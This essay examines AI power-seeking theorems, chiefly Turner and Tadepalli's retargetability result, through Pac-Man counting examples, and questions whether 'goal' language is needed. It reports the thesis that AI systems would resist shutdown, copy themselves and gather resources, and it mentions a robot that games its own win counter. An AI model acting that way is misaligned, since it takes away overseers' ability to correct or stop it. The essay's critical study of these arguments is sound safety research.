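# Parametric retargetability: can power-seeking be described without desires?

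## Why the wording of power-seeking theorems is disputed

Power-seeking theorems give mathematical conditions under which most versions of a decision-making system keep their options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown. AI safety researchers developed them to give a firmer basis to an older, informal argument that a capable machine would gather resources and resist shutdown almost whatever its purpose. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) called a decision procedure parametrically retargetable if reshuffling its inputs can redirect it from a small set of outcomes to a larger one. They showed that such a procedure tends to choose from the larger set, without referring to reward, utility or goals in their core theorem.

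Leaving out words about desire matters because people have argued for years over whether they belong in the subject. A claim that machines will "seek power" sounds like a claim about what machines want. If it is, anyone who doubts that machines want things can easily reject it. A claim that doesn't involve wanting avoids this objection, but it is then fair to ask what is left of the claim.

### Many ends, similar means

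The informal argument goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who predicted in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their utility functions against change. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

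Omohundro's standard example is a chess-playing robot. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a conference talk transcript, Omohundro (2009) warned that without very careful design such a robot would resist attempts to turn it off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the reasoning to a conditional: if the goal is to play good chess, and a robot that is off plays no chess, then the robot should try to stay on. The robot doesn't need to fear death, because staying on is a means to playing chess, as it would be to almost any other goal.

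The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He paired this with the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. If he is right, an outsider could predict some of a machine's intermediate aims without knowing its final goals.

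In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that certain things would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue those things. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and the law. Thorstad adds that people who argue that agents will pursue power because it is helpful often assume that artificial agents are well modelled as having and optimising goals. He doesn't challenge this assumption and objects to other parts of the argument instead, but the dispute over wording starts with this assumption.

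### The theorem about optimal policies

By the end of the 2010s some critics were answering that the whole worry came from projecting human motives onto software. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle the matter with a proof. (Later work usually dates their result to 2021, the year of the published version.)

They used a standard model of sequential decisions, the Markov decision process. It has a finite list of states, a list of actions, and a rule that gives the chance of each next state after each action. A policy is a table with one action for every state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, much as a utility function does to outcomes. A policy's total is the sum of the numbers for the states it visits, with later numbers shrunk by a discount rate. A policy is optimal for a given reward function if no other policy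 has a larger total.

One of their small environments has a starting state with three exits. One exit leads to shutdown, a single state that repeats forever. The left exit leads to a room with two inner states. A policy can stay in only one of them, and if it visits the other, it must step out and come back. The right exit leads to a similar room in which a policy can stay in either inner state.

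Which exit is optimal depends entirely on the rewards. In Thorstad's example, shutdown is optimal when it has a reward of 3, each inner state on the left has a reward of 2, and each on the right has a reward of 1. If the 3 is swapped with one of the 1s on the right, a policy that gives enough weight to later rewards should go right, and if it is swapped with a 2 on the left instead, such a policy should go left.

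Turner and colleagues turned this kind of exchange into a counting argument. If a reward function makes left strictly better than right, swapping the reward of each state in the left room with that of its counterpart in the right room makes right strictly better than left. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so among all the reshuffled versions of any reward function, at least as many favour right as favour left. The right room also has a second place to stay, which has no match on the left, so the two counts are not equal in general. A related argument shows that when policies maximise average reward over an unlimited future, and at least two states other than shutdown allow a policy to stay put, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere other than shutdown.

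"Most" here means most reshufflings, each counted once. It is not an estimate of how often engineers will pick a given kind of reward function, and Turner and colleagues themselves note that designers usually try to pick good ones.

The word "power" also has a technical meaning in this work. Roughly, the power of a state is the best reward any policy could collect from there onwards, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Under Turner and colleagues' scaling, shutdown then has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An inner state of the right room has a power of 2/3, the average when a policy can choose the better of two draws.

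The formal meaning of "seeking" is even further from ordinary usage. Under the formal definition, one action seeks more power than another when the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much power. The reason for taking the action doesn't matter, so an action chosen by a coin toss can count as seeking power. And because the definition requires only "at least as much", two actions that lead to equally powerful states each count as seeking more power than the other.

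### Suggestive names

Turner and colleagues concluded that the tendencies arise "not from anthropomorphism, but from certain graphical symmetries", and Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats the point. This accurately describes the proof, which swaps labels on a diagram and counts. But the rest of the paper still uses the vocabulary of agents, incentives and goals, and Turner and colleagues warn in the discussion that "average-optimal agents would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible." A reader who sees that sentence without the definitions will picture something with intentions.

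The complaint about such vocabulary dates back to early AI. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, attacked researchers who labelled parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL. In a passage quoted by Mitchell (2021) in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, he wrote that a programmer who gives the main loop such a label "is (until proven innocent) merely begging the question" and may fool many people, especially himself. He suggested calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still show that it implements some part of understanding. He also thought the General Problem Solver should have been called the Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher, according to C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*.

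Mitchell argues that these words mislead the public and can also, without experts noticing, shape how they think about their own systems, even when they know the words are shorthand. DeepMind's scientists, for example, know that AlphaGo, their Go-playing program, does not have goals in the way that people do.

Turner came to agree, and applied McDermott's warning to alignment research, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. "Reward" sounds like something attractive to its recipient, but in training it is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust a network, and Turner has argued that a trained system need not aim at that number. "Objective" can mean the formula that training minimises or something inside the trained system that governs its choices, and writers blur the two meanings. "Agent" suggests that the system has a will. Turner's list of such terms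 also includes "power-seeking", which appears in the titles of Turner's own papers and thesis. Turner and Tadepalli had already shown some of this unease in a footnote to the 2022 paper, where they admit to using "reward function" somewhat loosely when they imply that it describes a trained agent's goals.

Some researchers reject the criticism. They say that by "expectation" they mean only a weighted average, and that a critic who suspects a bad inference should point to it rather than object to the word. This seems fair, and it is close to what McDermott was asking for, which was to substitute a dull name for the term and check whether the argument still holds.

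The theorem can easily be restated without words like "agent" and "incentive", and it loses no content. If each state is assigned a number, and a table of actions is called top-scoring when no other table collects a larger discounted total, then for at least half of the reshufflings that break the tie between left and right, the top-scoring tables go right. The warning about deactivation is weaker when restated this way. It becomes the claim that, for most assignments of numbers, top-scoring tables do not end in the shutdown state if another ending is available. To conclude that a machine would obstruct its operators, one has to assume also that it behaves roughly like a top-scoring table for some assignment of numbers, and that its designers did not manage to find one of the harmless assignments. Either assumption may be true, and Turner and colleagues expected future work to extend the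 result from optimal policies to learned ones. But "agent" and "incentive" make both assumptions easy to overlook, and to that extent the complaint about names is sound.

Giving something a neutral name also doesn't rule out the property that the old name implied. A loop called G0034 might implement understanding, and a parameter called θ might do everything a goal does.

### What "having a goal" can mean

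Whether θ does so depends on what a goal is, and "having a goal" can mean at least four things. A chess program can illustrate them.

The most demanding sense of "goal" is a *felt want*. A program with a goal in this sense would long to win, or mind losing. Bostrom had this sense in mind when he objected to Omohundro's word "drive", which suggests a tug that willpower can sometimes resist. He observes that most people file tax returns, and that doing so helps with many other aims, but nobody would normally call this a drive. The web article *Instrumental convergence* makes a similar point about air travel: everyone on board has a ticket, but it would be silly to infer that passengers have an independent urge to buy tickets. So the convergence argument doesn't require a special craving for power, though it may still require a want of some other kind, such as for the final goal that power would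 serve.

A goal may also be an *internal representation* of a wanted outcome. A chess program, for example, may contain a structure that stands for winning and consult it when comparing moves. It can matter a good deal exactly what the structure stands for. Omohundro imagines a robot with an internal register that counts the games it has won. If its utility function refers to the register and not to the games, the robot can score perfectly by raising the count without playing. The program must also use the representation, since storing a file headed "aims" that it never reads would not give it any aims. Bostrom remarks that for an agent to "have" a set of motivations, the set may need to be functionally integrated with the agent's decision processes.

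Something in a system can also fill only the *goal role*, which is the function that a goal performs in producing behaviour. It fills this role if the system's behaviour varies with which outcome is marked out. A chess program, for example, might play to win when winning is marked out and give its pieces away when losing is. The program need not feel anything or contain a representation of checkmate, and the marking might be a single digit that an operator types in.

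Finally, a "goal" may be part of an *observer's description* of a system, justified because it helps predict what the system will do. Mitchell quotes Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, as saying that AlphaGo's goal is to beat the best human players. Anyone who treats the program that way will expect strong moves and will mostly be right, whatever goes on inside it. Economists have a more exact version, a theorem Omohundro cites in his talk, on which an agent must behave *as if* it maximised expected utility or else be open to exploitation. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will burn fuel driving in circles. An agent can behave as if it maximised expected utility without having a utility function written down inside it. Later in the talk, Omohundro makes the further claim, which needs its own argument, that the utility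 function must be explicitly represented because a system able to modify itself will need clearly defined goals.

The observer's description is easy to confuse with the goal role. A printed list of moves might happen to beat one particular opponent. During that game, "it is trying to win" would predict the moves fairly well. But the list has no place where a different outcome could be marked, so nothing in it fills the goal role. To identify the goal role, an observer has to know what the system would have done if a different outcome had been marked, and they can't learn that from watching a single game.

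Philosophers disagree about which of these are necessary for desire, and some state the convergence question in terms of desire. J. Dmitri Gallow, for example, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose intrinsic desires are completely unknown.

The theorem about optimal policies already assumes rather little, judged by the four senses. Its mathematics doesn't involve felt wants. It doesn't require internal representations either, since a policy is only a table and the reward function can be entirely outside it. The theorem does involve the goal role, because the optimal policy changes when the rewards are permuted, and the proof depends on that change. An observer could also use the reward function to predict what an optimal policy does. Turner and Tadepalli then removed the reward function and the optimality, and kept a parameter whose values can be permuted. This raises the question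 of which of the four senses is gone if a theorem needs only a permutable parameter.

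## Pac-Man with three endings: the theorem for maximisers, minimisers and satisficers

Turner and Tadepalli use an example small enough to check by hand to show what permuting a parameter does. It comes from Pac-Man, the arcade game in which a player steers a character round a maze, eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. Turner and colleagues had used the same game, without its scoring, to illustrate their result about avoiding shutdown. The newer version has only one fork and three endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish with either a cherry or an apple.

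Let A be the set containing only the ghost ending, and B the set containing the two fruit endings. Pac-Man can reach an ending in B only by staying alive, which leaves him more endings to choose from. In this example, "seeking power" means only that, and the count doesn't use the formal definition of power.

### Six ways to hand out three numbers

Suppose a utility function assigns 10 to one ending, 5 to another and 0 to the third, and Pac-Man goes to the ending with the highest utility. There are six ways to assign the three numbers.

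| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Where Pac-Man goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Four of the six lead to fruit and two lead to the ghost, because two of the three places the 10 can go are fruit. Any three different numbers, such as 1,000, 999 and −3, would give the same count.

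Turner and Tadepalli reach this count less directly, by swapping numbers, because that method still works when the whole table can't be written out. In the top row, the ghost has 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. Swapping the ghost's number with the cherry's gives 5, 10, 0, which leads to the cherry. Swapping the ghost's number with the apple's gives 0, 5, 10, which leads to the apple. The same two swaps turn the other ghost row, 10, 0, 5, into 0, 10, 5 and 5, 0, 10. Each ghost row therefore yields two fruit rows, and no fruit row turns up twice. This is enough to conclude that fruit rows outnumber ghost rows by at least two to one.

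### The theorem and its proof

To generalise the example, we can define a *decision procedure* as any rule that takes a setting of some parameter θ and gives the chance of each outcome. In the Pac-Man case, each setting of θ is a utility function, which is one row of the table. p(A | θ) is the chance that the procedure ends in A when the setting is θ. A setting *favours* B if p(B | θ) is greater than p(A | θ), favours A if it is smaller, and is a tie if the two are equal.

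The *orbit* of a setting is the set of all its permutations. The six rows of the table are one orbit. An orbit can be smaller if some numbers repeat. For example, the utilities 10, 0 and 0 have only three different arrangements, of which one favours the ghost and two favour fruit. Utilities of 11, 5 and 0 belong to a different orbit from 10, 5 and 0, because no reordering turns one list into the other. Every utility function belongs to exactly one orbit, so a result that holds in every orbit covers all utility functions, without assuming how probable each one is. If only some settings are allowed, the orbit includes only those.

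A procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if a single permutation turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. Swapping the ghost's number with the cherry's does this for a maximiser. If a procedure is simply retargetable, then in every orbit at least as many settings favour B as favour A. Turner and colleagues used "most" in this sense, which is rather weak because it allows a tie.

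The stronger property needs several permutations. A procedure is *n-fold retargetable* from A to B if, for every orbit, there are n permutations that meet three conditions:

1. Each permutation turns every setting in the orbit that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The settings that result are all allowed.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same setting, even if they start from different settings that favour A.

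An *orbit-level tendency* of strength n towards B means that in every orbit, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. Ties count for neither side. The paper's central result, Theorem 3.6, is that every procedure n-fold retargetable from A to B has an orbit-level tendency of strength n towards B.

The proof starts with any orbit in which k settings favour A. The first permutation maps these to k distinct settings, because a permutation can be undone and so never merges two settings into one. By the first two conditions, the resulting settings are all allowed and all favour B. Each of the other permutations also produces k such settings, which gives n batches in total. By the third condition, no setting appears in two batches, so the orbit contains at least n × k settings that favour B. In the Pac-Man orbit, k and n are both 2, and the four guaranteed settings are the four fruit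 rows.

The argument doesn't require θ to be a utility function, or even p to be a probability. Turner and Tadepalli say in a footnote that they often think of A and B as events with probabilities, but that the results don't require this. The hard part is showing that a given procedure meets the conditions, each of which can fail.

The second condition, about allowed settings, fails if the designers of a system can express only some utility functions. Suppose they can reward "fruit" but can't tell cherries from apples, so every allowed setting gives both fruits the same number. One allowed setting gives the ghost 10 and each fruit 0. The other two arrangements of these numbers give the fruits different numbers, so neither is allowed. The orbit therefore has only one member, which favours the ghost.

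A contrived example in the paper's appendix shows what goes wrong without the third condition. The utilities are now 1, 2 and 3. If we write the ghost's utility first, then the cherry's, then the apple's, the rule favours the ghost at 1-3-2, 2-1-3 and 3-2-1, and fruit at the other three arrangements. Swapping the ghost's utility with either the cherry's or the apple's turns every ghost arrangement into a fruit arrangement. But both swaps produce the same three fruit arrangements, so the rule favours fruit and the ghost equally often, and there is no two-to-one tendency.

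### Rules that don't maximise

Turner had already published the n-to-one count for optimal policies in a blog post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. In 2023 he added a note at the top calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". One of his reasons was that real-world policies are not optimal. That objection doesn't apply to Theorem 3.6, because maximising is only one of the procedures that satisfy it. Turner and Tadepalli repeat the Pac-Man count for three other procedures.

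A *minimiser* goes wherever the number is lowest. It ends with the ghost only if the ghost has the 0, which happens in two of the six settings, so it again ends with fruit in four.

A *Boltzmann chooser* picks at random but favours endings with higher utility. The chance of an ending with utility u is proportional to e^(u/T), where T is a positive number called the temperature. A low temperature makes the chooser behave almost like a maximiser, and a high one makes the endings almost equally likely. At a temperature of 1, utilities of 10, 5 and 0 have weights of about 22,026, 148 and 1, so the ending with utility 10 has a chance of about .993 and the other two share the remaining .007. As before, four settings favour fruit and two favour the ghost.

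A *satisficer* settles for anything good enough, an idea that goes back to the economist Herbert Simon in the 1950s. In Turner and Tadepalli's version, it chooses with equal probability among all the options whose utility reaches some threshold. If the threshold is 3, the endings with utility 10 and 5 qualify and the ending with utility 0 doesn't.

All four rules treat the two fruits alike, so the chance of getting a fruit depends only on the ghost's number. Each row below therefore covers two settings.

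| Ghost's number | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann, temperature 1 | Satisficer, threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | .007 | .5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | .993 | .5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| Settings for fruit : for ghost | 4 : 2 | 4 : 2 | 4 : 2 | 2 : 0 |

The satisficer, by contrast, is equally likely to choose the ghost or a fruit when the ghost has 10 or 5, because the ghost and exactly one fruit qualify. Only the two settings that give the ghost 0 strictly favour fruit, and the other four are ties. Turner and Tadepalli mark the ties correctly in their table, but they say in the caption that two-thirds of the settings strictly favour fruit under each of the four rules. The correct figure for the satisficer is one-third.

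The theorem still holds, because an orbit-level tendency compares only strict wins. A tendency of strength 2 requires at least twice as many settings for fruit as for the ghost, and 2 is at least twice 0. But the satisficer shows how little a tendency of strength 2 can imply. If the threshold is 7, only the 10 qualifies and the satisficer behaves like a maximiser, with a count of 4 : 2. If the threshold is 0, everything qualifies, fruit has a two-thirds chance at every setting, and the count is 6 : 0. If it is 11, nothing qualifies, the paper's definition gives every ending a chance of zero, and the count is 0 : 0. All of these count as tendencies of strength 2. A lemma in the paper gives a more cautious statement that is true in every case: B is at least as likely as A in at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit, which here is two-thirds.

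Raising the Boltzmann chooser's temperature makes the numbers matter less, but in this example it increases the number of settings that favour fruit. Above a temperature of about 10.4, even a ghost with the full 10 is less likely than the two fruits put together, so all six settings favour fruit. At a temperature of 20, for instance, a ghost with 10 has a chance of about .42. As the temperature rises further, the chance of fruit approaches two-thirds, which is the fruits' share of the endings.

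Proposition A.11 in the paper adds three rules to the four in the table: maximising with ties broken at random, drawing a few options at random and taking the best of them, and quantilising. If the second rule draws twice from the three endings, with repeats allowed, it picks the ending with the 10 five times in nine, the one with the 5 three times in nine and the one with the 0 once in nine. The ghost is then more likely than the other two endings together only when it has the 10, so the count is again 4 : 2. A *quantiliser* ranks the options by utility and draws at random from the top slice, such as the top half. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximising.

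Satisficing and quantilising matter to AI safety because one natural response to worries about maximisers is to build something less ambitious. The proposition is discouraging for anyone who hopes this will be enough, because reducing a rule's ambition doesn't by itself make more of the utility functions in an orbit lead to the smaller set. For the quantiliser, though, the proof assumes that the draw starts from a uniform distribution, in which every option is equally likely before any ranking. If the starting distribution instead gives the ghost .8 and each fruit .1, and the "top slice" is everything, Pac-Man meets the ghost with a chance of .8 at every setting, and the count is 0 : 6. So whether quantilising has the tendency depends on the starting distribution as well as on the utilities.

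Most of these results also apply when we are unsure which utility function a system will have. We then use a probability distribution over utility functions, and permuting the distribution means permuting every utility function in it. Turner and Tadepalli prove six of the seven cases in this form, but state the quantiliser result only for single utility functions.

### Why two options aren't always twice as good as one

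So far the larger set has won because it has more members. The proposition uses a slightly different condition, that B must *contain n copies* of A.

The definition treats each option as a list of probabilities, one for each outcome. With the outcomes ordered ghost, cherry, apple, meeting the ghost for certain is (1, 0, 0), the cherry is (0, 1, 0) and the apple is (0, 0, 1). B contains n copies of A if there are n permutations of the outcomes, each of which turns A into some part of B and leaves the other copies unchanged. Each permutation must also undo itself when applied twice, as a swap does. Swapping ghost and cherry turns A into the cherry without affecting the apple, and swapping ghost and apple turns A into the apple without affecting the cherry, so B contains two copies of A. Each permutation must also leave the full menu of available options the same, though it may move options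 around within it.

Now suppose going right no longer guarantees a particular fruit. Instead, Pac-Man chooses between two gambles, one with a .3 chance of the cherry and a .7 chance of the apple, and the other with the chances reversed. A is still {(1, 0, 0)}, but B is now {(0, .3, .7), (0, .7, .3)}. There are still two options on the right and one on the left, but B no longer contains a copy of A, because reordering the entries of (1, 0, 0) always gives another certain outcome.

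With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, this happens to make no difference to a maximiser. If the ghost has utility 5, the better gamble is worth at least .7 × 10 = 7, so going right is still best in four settings out of six. But if the utilities are 10, 9 and 0 and the ghost has 9, the better gamble is worth only 7, and the maximiser goes left. It also goes left when the ghost has 10, so it now chooses death in four settings and a gamble in two. The tendency has to hold in every orbit, and in this one it is reversed.

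The difference between having more options and containing copies of the smaller set matters outside Pac-Man, because few real choices have certain results. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness in an environment can make their similarity requirement hard to satisfy, and they hoped later work would cover sets of options that are almost similar. A slight imbalance would probably weaken the result only slightly in most cases, but the gamble example shows that a large one can reverse it, and the theorem doesn't establish how large the imbalance has to be.

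If the symmetry does hold, the effect can be very strong. *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* describes a case where dying leaves two possible endings and living leaves 51. The 51 contain 25 copies of the pair, with one ending left over, so the theorem guarantees that living is at least as good as dying in 25 out of 26 arrangements. Direct counting gives a slightly higher figure, because if all 53 utilities differ, the highest falls on a living ending in 51 out of 53 arrangements. Only the ratio matters for the guarantee, so it would be the same with one death ending and 25 living ones. Turner reasons that in an environment as rich as the real world, with trillions of things to do while alive and very few after shutdown, nearly every arrangement would make survival optimal.

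### Why it is enough to look only at expected utility

The seven rules look quite different, and proving the result for each one separately would leave open whether it holds for an eighth. Turner and Tadepalli avoid this problem by finding a feature that the seven rules share.

The feature is *invariance under joint permutation*. Suppose the satisficer has a threshold of 3, and the ghost is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. The ghost then has a one-half chance of being chosen. If we swap the ghost and the apple, both as labels and in the list of utilities, the apple is worth 10 and the ghost 0, and the apple now has the one-half chance. The probability depends on the utilities, regardless of which ending has which utility. A rule that always sent Pac-Man to the ghost would fail this test, because relabelling the ghost would not change where he went.

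Any rule passes the test if it depends only on the options' expected utilities. An option's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility. Relabelling the outcomes in both the list of probabilities and the list of utilities only changes the order of the addition, so the expected utilities stay the same, and so does any choice that depends only on them.

Theorem A.13 generalises this. If B contains n copies of A, and the copying permutations leave the menu unchanged, then every procedure whose choice probabilities depend only on expected utilities and the number of options has an orbit-level tendency of strength n towards B. This holds even for rules that seem designed to avoid striving, such as choosing only among options whose expected utility is exactly 1, or tossing a coin to decide between satisficing and the Boltzmann rule.

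The proof works by showing that such a procedure is n-fold retargetable. Let u be a setting that favours A, let φ be one of the copying permutations, and let B₁ be the copy of A that it produces. Then:

p(A | φu) = p(B₁ | u) ≤ p(B | u) < p(A | u) = p(B₁ | φu) ≤ p(B | φu)

Both equalities hold by invariance, since A has the same probability before the swap as its copy has afterwards, and vice versa. The two "at most" signs hold because B₁ is part of B. The strict inequality in the middle is the assumption that u favours A. Together, these relations imply that B is more likely than A after the swap. For the Boltzmann chooser, if the ghost has utility 10, the cherry has utility 5 and the swap exchanges them, the six values round to .007, .007, .007, .993, .993 and .993.

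We still need to show that different swaps give different settings, which is where the contrived rule failed. Suppose they don't. Then there are two settings that favour the ghost, u and v, such that swapping ghost and cherry in u gives the same setting, w, as swapping ghost and apple in v. The apple is as likely in w as the ghost is in v. Swapping ghost and cherry doesn't change the apple's chance, so the apple is also as likely in u as the ghost is in v. But u favours the ghost, so the ghost is more likely than the apple in u, and therefore more likely in u than in v. The same argument with the cherry shows that the ghost is more likely in v than in u. These can't both be true, so the two swaps can't give the same setting.

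The theorem does not cover the contrived rule because that rule depends on more than the endings' numbers. It favours the ghost when the ghost has 1, the cherry 3 and the apple 2, but not when the cherry and apple swap numbers. A procedure that depended only on the numbers would treat the two cases alike. The theorem does not cover the quantiliser with a bias towards the ghost for a similar reason, since its odds depend partly on which ending is which.

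### What remains of wanting

In everyday terms, someone who wants an outcome is drawn towards it, and more strongly the more they want it. Neither the direction nor the strength of this pull affects the count.

The minimiser is weaker evidence for the point about direction than it seems because, as Turner and Tadepalli note, minimising a utility function is the same as maximising its negative. A minimiser could be a maximiser whose utilities were written with the wrong sign, and its 4 : 2 count repeats the maximiser's.

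A better example is a rule that always takes the option with the middle number. It depends only on expected utilities, so Theorem A.13 applies. The six settings confirm this, since the ghost has the 5 in two of them and fruit has it in four. The rule therefore chooses fruit as often as the maximiser does, but no rewriting of the numbers could turn it into a maximiser. It takes the 5 over the 10 when offered 10, 5 and 0, and the 10 over the 5 when offered 20, 10 and 5, so its choices don't rank the two numbers consistently.

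The tendency to stay alive does not measure how much a system wants to stay alive. The satisficer is indifferent between 5 and 10, and a Boltzmann chooser's preference for higher values can be arbitrarily weak. In the Pac-Man case, a rule with a weak preference ends with fruit at more settings than one with a strong preference.

The tendency isn't a preference in the ordinary sense either. Someone who prefers fruit to death and music to fruit should prefer music to death, but tendencies can be circular. Suppose a parameter has three settings. Outcomes X, Y and Z have probabilities 1/6, 3/6 and 2/6 at the first setting, 2/6, 1/6 and 3/6 at the second, and 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 at the third. X is likelier than Y at two of the three settings, Y is likelier than Z at two, and Z is likelier than X at two. Turner and Tadepalli prove only a limited form of transitivity, and this example shows that the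 full form is false. This is the voting paradox, in which each of three candidates beats one rival and loses to the other. It arises because the tendency is a count over many settings, which can be circular even when the odds at each setting are not.

All the rules that Theorem A.13 covers still take a parameter that gives each outcome a number. Such a parameter may be called *outcome-indexed*. As in the theorem about optimal policies, the numbers can be entirely outside the system, so felt wants and internal representations are still unnecessary. Something still plays the role of a goal, because behaviour varies with which outcome the numbers mark out. For example, at a temperature of 1, moving the 10 from the ghost to the cherry moves nearly all of the Boltzmann chooser's probability from death to fruit. The middle-number rule has a goal in this thin sense too, since the operator can send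 Pac-Man to any ending by giving it the 5. Only rules that ignore the numbers, such as a satisficer whose threshold every outcome meets, have nothing that plays this role.

The example also assumes that Pac-Man reaches whatever ending the rule selects, since all the rules here choose among endings, not moves. A Pac-Man who moves at random will probably run into a ghost early on, but one who picks a random ending and heads for it will usually have to survive. Reaching a chosen ending takes some competence, and that competence is a good part of what people normally mean when they say that something pursues a goal. The description of the procedure already includes it before the counting starts.

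Still, the numbers are used only in Theorem A.13, where they are a convenient way to show that a procedure is retargetable. Theorem 3.6 requires only settings that can be permuted, and those settings need not assign anything to the ghost, the cherry or the apple.

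## A die that decides between living and dying: the theorem with no utility at all

Turner and Tadepalli give an example in which the parameter is just a whole number from 1 to 6 and assigns nothing to any ending. Under their *numerical rule*, Pac-Man goes to the ghost if the number is 1 and survives if it is anything else. We can picture the numbers as the faces of a die, though the rule doesn't involve rolling one. The rule has no utilities, compares no options, and doesn't specify which fruit Pac-Man gets when he survives.

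Theorem 3.6 uses permutations, which here are reshufflings of the six numbers. They can turn any number into any other, so all six form a single orbit. Only the number 1 favours death. There are five swaps that exchange 1 with another number, and each turns 1 into a different allowed number that favours survival. The rule is therefore 5-fold retargetable from death to survival. (Turner and Tadepalli say only that the rule is retargetable, but the 5 follows from their definition.) The theorem then guarantees at least five settings that favour survival for each one that favours death, a ratio we could also have got by reading the rule.

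This ratio compares numbers of settings, not chances of survival. If the number is picked by rolling a fair die, Pac-Man survives five times in six. If the die is loaded to show a 1 nine times in ten, he usually dies, but the ratio is still 5 to 1.

Turner and Tadepalli's example of a rule that isn't retargetable is a *stubborn* rule, which sends Pac-Man to the ghost whatever the number is. Reshuffling the numbers can't help him, because they all lead to death. A rule that always sent him to the fruit would also ignore its number, yet it would count as retargetable from death to survival, because the conditions apply only to settings that favour death and this rule has none. The word "retargetable" is therefore slightly misleading. It means only that any settings that favour death have enough counterparts that favour survival, which doesn't imply that anyone could redirect the rule by changing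 its input.

The theorem is even more general than this, because, as Turner and Tadepalli remark, A and B need not be events with probabilities. In the formal definition, A and B are just two names, and each setting gives each of them a number. One function in their appendix takes the value 2, which no probability can. Suppose a street has six houses, and house 1 has more cats than dogs while the other five have more dogs than cats. The street is 5-fold retargetable from cats to dogs, and it has an orbit-level tendency of strength 5 towards dogs. This is a correct application of Theorem 3.6, but nobody would conclude that the street seeks dogs.

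### Reversing the die

Suppose we reverse the numerical rule, so that 1 gives survival and the other five numbers give death. Each of the same five swaps now turns the safe number into a different fatal one. The reversed rule is therefore 5-fold retargetable from survival to death, and the theorem gives a tendency of strength 5 towards dying, even though Pac-Man still has two fruit endings and one ghost ending.

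The paper is titled *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, but the reversed die is parametrically retargetable and tends to do the opposite. This doesn't refute the theorem, which always specifies a direction, from A to B. But the title omits the direction, and the informal explanation adds that B is the larger set of outcomes. The size of either set doesn't appear in Theorem 3.6. The ratio depends on the number of faces, not the number of endings, so even with the original die it is 5, although there are only twice as many ways to survive as to die. Turner and Tadepalli remark that survival can't be retargeted back to death in the Pac-Man example, because there are two fruits and one ghost. That is true of a maximiser, but a single swap can retarget the reversed die from survival to death.

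We can call a parameter of this kind a *bare label*, meaning that its settings are a finite list of names and every reshuffling of the list is allowed. For a bare label, the theorem's hypothesis and conclusion are equivalent. Turner and Tadepalli don't say so, but it follows from their definitions. If *a* of the settings favour A and *b* favour B, the procedure is *n*-fold retargetable from A to B exactly when *b* is at least *n* × *a*.

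Theorem 3.6 proves half of this, because it shows that an n-fold retargetable procedure has at least n × a settings that favour B. For the other half, if b is at least n × a, we can choose n non-overlapping batches of a settings each from those that favour B. For each batch, we use a permutation that swaps its members one for one with the settings that favour A and leaves everything else alone. Each permutation turns every setting that favours A into an allowed setting that favours B. Because the batches don't overlap, different permutations never send settings that favour A to the same setting, so all three conditions hold. If a is zero, there is nothing to check, and the procedure is n-fold retargetable for every n.

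For example, suppose 1 and 2 are fatal and the other four numbers are safe. One permutation swaps 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, and another swaps 1 with 5 and 2 with 6, so the rule is 2-fold retargetable from death to survival. The highest possible n for each division of the six faces is as follows.

| Fatal faces | Safe faces | Highest n, death to survival | Highest n, survival to death |
|---|---|---|---|
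| 0 | 6 | no limit | none |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | none |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | none |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | none | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | none | 5 |
| 6 | 0 | none | no limit |

A theorem can still be useful when its hypothesis is equivalent to its conclusion, as long as the hypothesis is easier to check. Turner and Tadepalli regard this as a crucial merit of their results, which are meant to show what most settings lead to even when computing what any particular setting leads to is impractical. A bare label loses this advantage because, unless we know more about the rule, we can only check that a swap turns death into survival by looking up what the rule does before and after the swap. Once we have checked enough swaps to apply the theorem, we have already counted the settings.

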